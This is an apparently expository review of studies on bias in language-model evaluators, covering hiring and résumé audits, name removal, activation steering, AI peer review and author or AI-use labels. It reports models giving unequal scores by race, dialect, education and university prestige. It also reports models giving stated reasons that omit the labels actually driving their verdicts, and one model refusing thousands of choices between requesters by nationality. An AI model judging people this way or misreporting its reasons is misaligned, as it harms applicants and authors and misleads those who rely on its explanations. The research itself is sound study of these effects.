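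Three leading models of the time favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about the company Meta and the models answered yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. It remained after the researchers removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's description. They found no mention of race or gender in the models' written explanations, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias.

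These results suggest that the gap is not purely an artefact, because it changed in size but not in direction. They are more consistent with overcorrection, which a simple test can miss.

In status characteristics theory, a category is salient when it differentiates the people present. Gao and colleagues showed each model one applicant at a time, with no memory of the others, so race should count for more when a model compares applicants side by side. Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid reported this pattern. Models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals singly, and penalised some of them when they ranked appeals together.

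Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the result held for hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, which rated, accepted or ranked applicants whose names signalled race and gender. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. When the researchers planted a disparity of half a standard deviation in the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48, so a disparity of that size was detectable. They could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one in the aid study for the hiring rankings, but not for lending or triage.

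The order in which the prompt listed applicants affected their ranking about as much as their names did. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 of a place. In standardised terms, this was roughly twice the largest effect of race, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave the models obvious tests, in which four applicants had files that were identical except for the names. The models always declared a tie. When an open question asked them what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also always declared a tie when the files differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a preference. When the researchers varied the quality of the files to disguise the test, the models mentioned bias only 2% of the time.

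Forcing a model to choose between résumés it would otherwise rate as equal can create a gap in selection rates. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used nine models to compare résumés with and without a paragraph suggesting an ethnic background. Seven of the models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when they were allowed to. When forced to choose, the models usually picked whichever résumé came first, and in one result a group's selection rate was only 39% of the comparison group's. An auditor who saw only that figure would report severe discrimination.

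Artefacts can explain much of the disagreement about names, where gaps are a few points wide and change with the prompt, but they explain the dialect findings poorly. All 19 of Törnberg's models rated the dialect speaker as less hireable, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found bias against tweets in African American English whether models rated texts separately or compared them. According to its title, the bias was larger under comparison, which the salience premise predicts but Vohra and Ravikiran did not find for names. This difference is likely because a name prompts models to give the answer that post-training rewards, while a dialect does not.

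### What removing names does and does not fix

Evaluators usually infer an applicant's category from the name and base their expectations on that category. Deleting the name from an application should therefore remove any gap the name alone causes, whichever group it favours. This would end both Llama-3.1-8B's preference for Black names and GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white ones. It would not change the effect of "decisive" and "empathetic" on salaries, or the penalty for older applicants, whose graduation year would still be visible.

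Removing names from résumés leaves other signs of who the applicant is. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, with no names, and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. The 18 models they tested identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, and activities and hobbies revealed gender. Résumés with Chinese and white male markers tended to rank highest, and those with Indian and Malay female markers near the bottom. Some activities might be relevant to a job, as a robotics club would be for an engineer, but the Chinese version also won most often in a further test of four models where only the stated language differed.

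Deleting the languages would not hide applicants' backgrounds either. In their Australian résumés, Chen and Xiao listed English as every applicant's language and varied only a paragraph on community work and interests. The models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, their success rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

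A hiring system can identify an applicant's group without scoring that group lower. In Chen and Xiao's study, the average scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues found larger disparities partly because they counted how often each group received the top score for a job, which a tiny difference can decide. Real shortlists often work the same way, so small gaps can matter when many similar applicants compete for a few places.

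Applicants who use a language model to write their résumé may unknowingly add clues to their gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined model-written German résumés after names were removed and the wording was made gender-neutral. Gender was still easy to detect, while ethnicity was not. One clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a skilled worker, which consistently marked the women's résumés.

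An applicant's university can also reveal their race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured applicants linked to two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. An employer could remove education, hobbies and community work too, but would then lose information about who can do the job.

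Karvonen and Marks tried removing the category from the model instead of the résumé. They compared the numbers a model computes internally for texts about Black and white people, and about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differs. They then moved the model's internal state to the midpoint along those directions while it processed applications. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, including the one with universities, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. It also removes only the categories that someone has chosen to look for, so an edit for race and gender would not remove a penalty for age.

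## Prestige and credentials in automated evaluation

A name suggests which category a person belongs to, while a university, an academic title or a list of publications suggests how much others respect that person's work, which is closer to the prestige Podolny studied among banks and wineries. Peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before publication, is a good place to test whether prestige sways language models, because an author's university can be changed without changing the paper. Models already review papers. According to Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the organisers of the AI conference AAAI-26 showed committee members an AI-generated review of each of 22,977 papers.

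### Harvard or Bridgewater State

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the authors' names from ten recent articles in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They attributed each article to 40 invented authors, whose names suggested different races and sexes, at four universities. Two had high prestige, Harvard and Stanford, and two in the same states had low prestige, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged every combination 50 times on five measures, sometimes as a journal editor and sometimes as a specialist reviewer. Including the anonymous versions, this produced 402,500 responses.

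Showing an author's identity lowered the share of reviews that recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. This result is uncertain because only 500 of the reviews with a recommendation were anonymous, and about 41 of those recommended rejection. Chance could easily shift that rate by a point, so the drop is only about one and a half standard errors. Howell and colleagues report much greater confidence, probably because they grouped reviews by author name when calculating the margin of error, which leaves the anonymous reviews as a single group.

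The comparison between universities is more reliable, because each side has 40,000 reviews per measure. The editor scored the quality of papers from the low-prestige universities about 1.0% lower, and the reviewer scored it 0.6% lower. The rate of recommendations to reject these papers was also 0.5 points higher. A low-prestige affiliation therefore hurt an author less than anonymity did. In the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper, by contrast, human reviewers were harsher when the paper named the unknown author than when it named no author.

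Because dozens of comparisons will produce some differences by chance, Howell and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With this correction, the editor's scores were still significantly lower in all three fields, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. The reviewer's scores were still significantly lower only in the physical sciences. Prestige had no significant effect on rejection within any one field after correction, and the overall 0.5-point effect was only just significant.

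Women did worse relative to men at the low-prestige universities than at the high-prestige ones, by 0.6% in the reviewer's scores and 1.6 points in recommendations to reject, and this result also survived. It departs from the combining model in the same direction as Kline and colleagues' finding about Black women applicants.

All these effects are small, and a 1% lower score is less than one point out of 100. But a leading journal had already accepted every paper, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test this.

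They also looked for the associations behind the scores by having another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same names, universities and fields. Their estimates imply that the CVs of people at low-prestige universities listed about 63% fewer publications. These people were also much less likely to have tenure (a permanent post), although tenure is in fact more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model gave tenure to 55% of men and 31% of women, compared with 54% and 41% in American national data. The CVs therefore exaggerate some real differences and reverse another. They do not show what GPT-4o-mini associates with these universities, since a different model wrote them.

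### Other models, other papers

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and compared the ratings. The final rating was the same in most comparisons, but when it differed, all nine models favoured the highly ranked university more often. For papers the conference had rejected, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the version from the highly ranked university in 26.9% of comparisons and to the version from the lower-ranked one in 7.6%.

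A model's final rating doesn't show all of its preferences. Before answering, the model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and researchers can use those probabilities to calculate a weighted average. Two versions of a paper might both receive a 6 while their averages are 6.03 and 5.98. For papers the conference had rejected, the table shows how often each university scored higher on the final rating and on the weighted average.

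| Model | Final rating: stronger ahead | Final rating: weaker ahead | Average rating: stronger ahead | Average rating: weaker ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 67.1% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 60.9% | 25.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 51.8% | 30.8% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that post-training may have masked the preference without removing it. The figures fit that explanation, but they measure only how often one university led, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of a whole point.

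Other signs of standing had similar effects. Models generally rated a paper higher when its author was a senior professor rather than an undergraduate, or had 100 publications at leading venues rather than none. Some reviews openly cited affiliation. One read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (Carnegie Mellon University), and in another, the model took an address at the University of Lagos as a sign of limited resources.

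Leysen and colleagues cite Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, as an exception to the usual finding of a prestige advantage. Alharbi had a model review ICLR 2026 submissions anonymously and under high- and low-prestige affiliations. Macharla Vasu and colleagues and Howell and colleagues tested models that were old by the end of 2026. Leysen and colleagues tested newer ones, but they varied what a paper disclosed about AI use, not the author's university.

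### Whom a model helps

If models simply deferred to rank, they should also favour professors over students in other decisions. In *Need or Reputation*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who receives emails requesting a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV. In a pilot, the models approved every request. The researchers then allowed each model to help only one of four people: an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher or a tenured professor. The table shows whom each model chose most often.

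| Model | Article | Dataset | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | PhD candidate, 100% | PhD candidate, 100% | PhD candidate, 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PhD candidate, 93.4% | PhD candidate, 96.4% | PhD candidate, 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PhD candidate, 78.2% | PhD candidate, 64.5% | Tenured professor, 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PhD candidate, 98.8% | PhD candidate, 77.5% | PhD candidate, 39.8% |
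| Gemma 3n | Tenured professor, 59.1% | Tenured professor, 48.9% | Postdoctoral researcher, 78.4% |

The models did not favour the lowest rank either, choosing an undergraduate in only 355 of 8,288 decisions. In 353 of those, the undergraduate came first in the list. Gemma's preference for professors is also doubtful, since its choices for articles and datasets changed with the order of the options.

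The results are strong evidence that the models do not simply defer to rank. They are weaker evidence about status beliefs, because someone can think a professor more capable and still send the article to a student who needs it more. When the models chose a PhD candidate, they typically wrote that a dissertation is urgent and comes at a vulnerable stage of a career. When they chose a professor, they mentioned credibility and accountability. They wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not describe what caused the choice.

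In a second experiment, the two requesters had the same rank but came from different countries. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude chose the person from the Global South, a grouping that includes most poorer countries, in 75% to 87% of decisions. AlDahoul and colleagues found that this preference mostly followed country income. They estimated that if the two countries had equal incomes, the chance of choosing the Global South requester would fall to 35% for GPT-4o, 48% for Claude and 60% for Gemini. The smaller models Llama and Gemma chose the Global South requester only 30% and 15% of the time, and tended to cite the other country's strong academic tradition as the reason.

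AlDahoul and colleagues describe an earlier email experiment in which researchers were less likely to send articles to requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to those with German names. The small models behaved like these researchers, while the large models did the reverse. A single account of what models learn from text cannot easily explain both patterns.

### Labels on a text

A label of only a few words about the writer can also change a verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of texts and asked which was better and why. Half of the pairs were answers to factual questions, and half were short stories. They attached a label to each text, such as "written by a human expert in the field", then swapped the labels and asked again. They measured how much the swap changed the share of verdicts favouring the first text.

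The models generally preferred texts by humans to texts by AI, and preferred both to texts of unknown origin. GPT-4o also ranked experts above other humans. When GPT-4o judged factual answers, swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" shifted its choices by 18 points, and swapping "human" and "unknown" shifted them by 7. It never mentioned the expert label in its reasons.

The table shows the effect of four other labels on judgements of stories. A positive figure means that the model favoured the first label.

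| Model | Educated or uneducated | Old or young | Male or female | Black or white | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 29 | −6 | 4 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 15 | −2 | 8 | 5.5% |

Education is a standard example of a diffuse status characteristic, and here it affected how the models judged finished stories. The models had the stories themselves, so education could not have worked by filling in missing information about the writer's skill. Gender and race, the theory's other standard examples, had little effect.

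The models' stated reasons were a poor guide to which labels affected their choices. Another model, Qwen3-235B, shifted by 74 points towards stories by "educated" writers but mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons. When judging factual answers, it mentioned the writer's ethnicity 46% of the time, although the ethnicity labels barely changed its choices. Across all labels and models, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. That fits Podolny's view that people rely on status more when quality is harder to judge, though each figure comes from only 100 pairs of texts.

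A filename can also act as a label. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three recent models rated the writing in 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10 under names such as "Document_from_Catherine" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". All three rated the writing slightly higher under human names than under AI names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. In an earlier round with four texts that Popov wrote without AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured the AI names by 0.12 points.

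The effects also varied between texts. Gemini 4 Argon marked an economics answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but a book extract 0.35 points lower. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, less than a fifth of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts. A status belief should push ratings in the same direction each time, so it cannot account for most of that variation. Popov asked the models only for a number, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have mentioned the filename.

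Some labels change a verdict through stereotypes about the writer's opinions, without changing how competent the writer seems. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to rate their agreement with statements on political and social topics. All four agreed less when the same statements were attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should be expected to oppose independence.

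Many authors must now label their papers with a statement of how they used AI. Leysen and colleagues put different versions of this statement into 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and had six AI reviewers rate every paper. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference to the ratings. Three of the six reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision, and all six gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done everything.

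Although a reader might reasonably trust experiments run by AI less, Leysen and colleagues argue that the reviewers were responding to who had done the work, because they marked the papers down without checking any code or data. The statement that AI had done everything was also the only statement of AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility, which may explain some of the penalty.

They then simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers. One reviewer, a model called Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating. The statement about an AI agent lowered its most likely rating by 0.11 on a ten-point scale and its average rating by 0.44. Among papers the conference would otherwise have accepted, the statement raised the share rejected by 13 percentage points when papers were ranked by most likely rating and by 77 points when they were ranked by average rating,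 beyond the changes seen when the same reviewer rated the papers again. The preferences that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found in average ratings could therefore be harmless in one reviewing system and decisive in another.

### Did post-training miss prestige?

Howell and colleagues suggest that prestige has a more consistent effect than race or gender because developers have trained models to treat people of different races and sexes evenly, but have not targeted the preference for prestigious universities.

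Some evidence supports this. All nine of Macharla Vasu and colleagues' models favoured highly ranked universities, but some favoured men and others women. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, education and age mattered much more than gender or race, although the researchers stated all four equally plainly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2,054 times to choose between requesters from different countries, typically on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discrimination, but it never refused to choose between people of different academic ranks.

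But the first half of the conjecture holds only for some models. In Bone and colleagues' comparison, post-training removed a clear penalty for Black names in only two of the ten models. Post-training had little to correct if most models never had a large racial penalty on such tasks.

The contrasts may also differ in strength. Harvard and Bridgewater State are far apart in prestige, as are 100 leading publications and none, and "uneducated" is close to an insult. The contrast between "male" and "female" is not comparably strong, so a larger effect for education need not mean that anyone corrected the effect of gender.

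Education and research record are more closely connected to writing papers than race or gender is. In the combining model, a closer connection means shorter paths and a stronger effect on expectations. An evaluator never trained against prejudice could therefore also respond more strongly to credentials than to race or gender.

Post-training might have strengthened the preference for prestige. In Bone and colleagues' comparison, post-training made models better at judging qualifications but also added an age penalty. A model that learns to reward good credentials may also learn to reward a famous university.

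The decisive test would have the same models rate the same papers before and after post-training, changing the author's race, gender or university. Researchers would need to choose signals that people find about equally strong, perhaps by using universities that are closer in rank, and to measure average ratings, since final ratings hide small differences. If the conjecture is right, all three gaps will appear before post-training and only the university gap will remain afterwards. If the race and gender gaps are missing from the start, there was nothing to correct. If the university gap appears or grows during post-training, the developers' methods created or widened it. The test would need many papers, because models' ratings are noisier before post-training.

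### Hiding the author

The simplest way to prevent an author's prestige from influencing a review is to hide it. In a randomised trial with human reviewers at the *American Economic Review* in the 1980s, hiding authors' identities had little effect on acceptance rates for people at top-ranked universities but lowered them for people at universities ranked just below. Howell and colleagues argue that blinding should work better with a model than with a person, because the model sees only the text it receives. They also consider blinding more reliable than telling a model to be fair, since such instructions often have superficial or unstable effects.

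The same approach suits other labels. A conference can require authors to disclose their use of AI without passing the statement to an automated reviewer, as Leysen and colleagues suggest. Popov proposes scrambling filenames and other metadata before a model reads a document.

Blinding fails if the model recognises the paper. Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names, but GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles. It had no internet access, and the journal published the articles after the model's training data ended, but that data already contained the titles and names from earlier drafts and press coverage. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify any author.

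A model may also guess the author of a paper it has never seen. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. When the other four worked on similar topics, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first in 42% of cases, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Twenty graduate researchers did so in only 11% of cases, which is below chance and therefore a poor baseline for the model.

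When Gloire and Mitra used a different database to find four wrong candidates closer to the true author, the model's advantage over chance seems to have disappeared. Its shortlists averaged 2.78 names and included the true author about 51% of the time, while random shortlists of that length would include the author 56% of the time. Real reviewers also don't have a list of five candidates, but they do have the full paper, whose references can reveal the author.

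Memory is therefore the greater threat for now. Models are most likely to have memorized papers that circulated widely as drafts or attracted press attention, and prominent researchers probably write more than their share of those. Anonymous review could then hide unknown authors while leaving some famous ones identifiable. An editor can check for this by asking the model to name a paper's author before requesting a review. A correct answer shows that blinding has failed, but blinding may also have failed after a wrong answer, since a model may connect a paper with a prestigious laboratory without being able to name the author.
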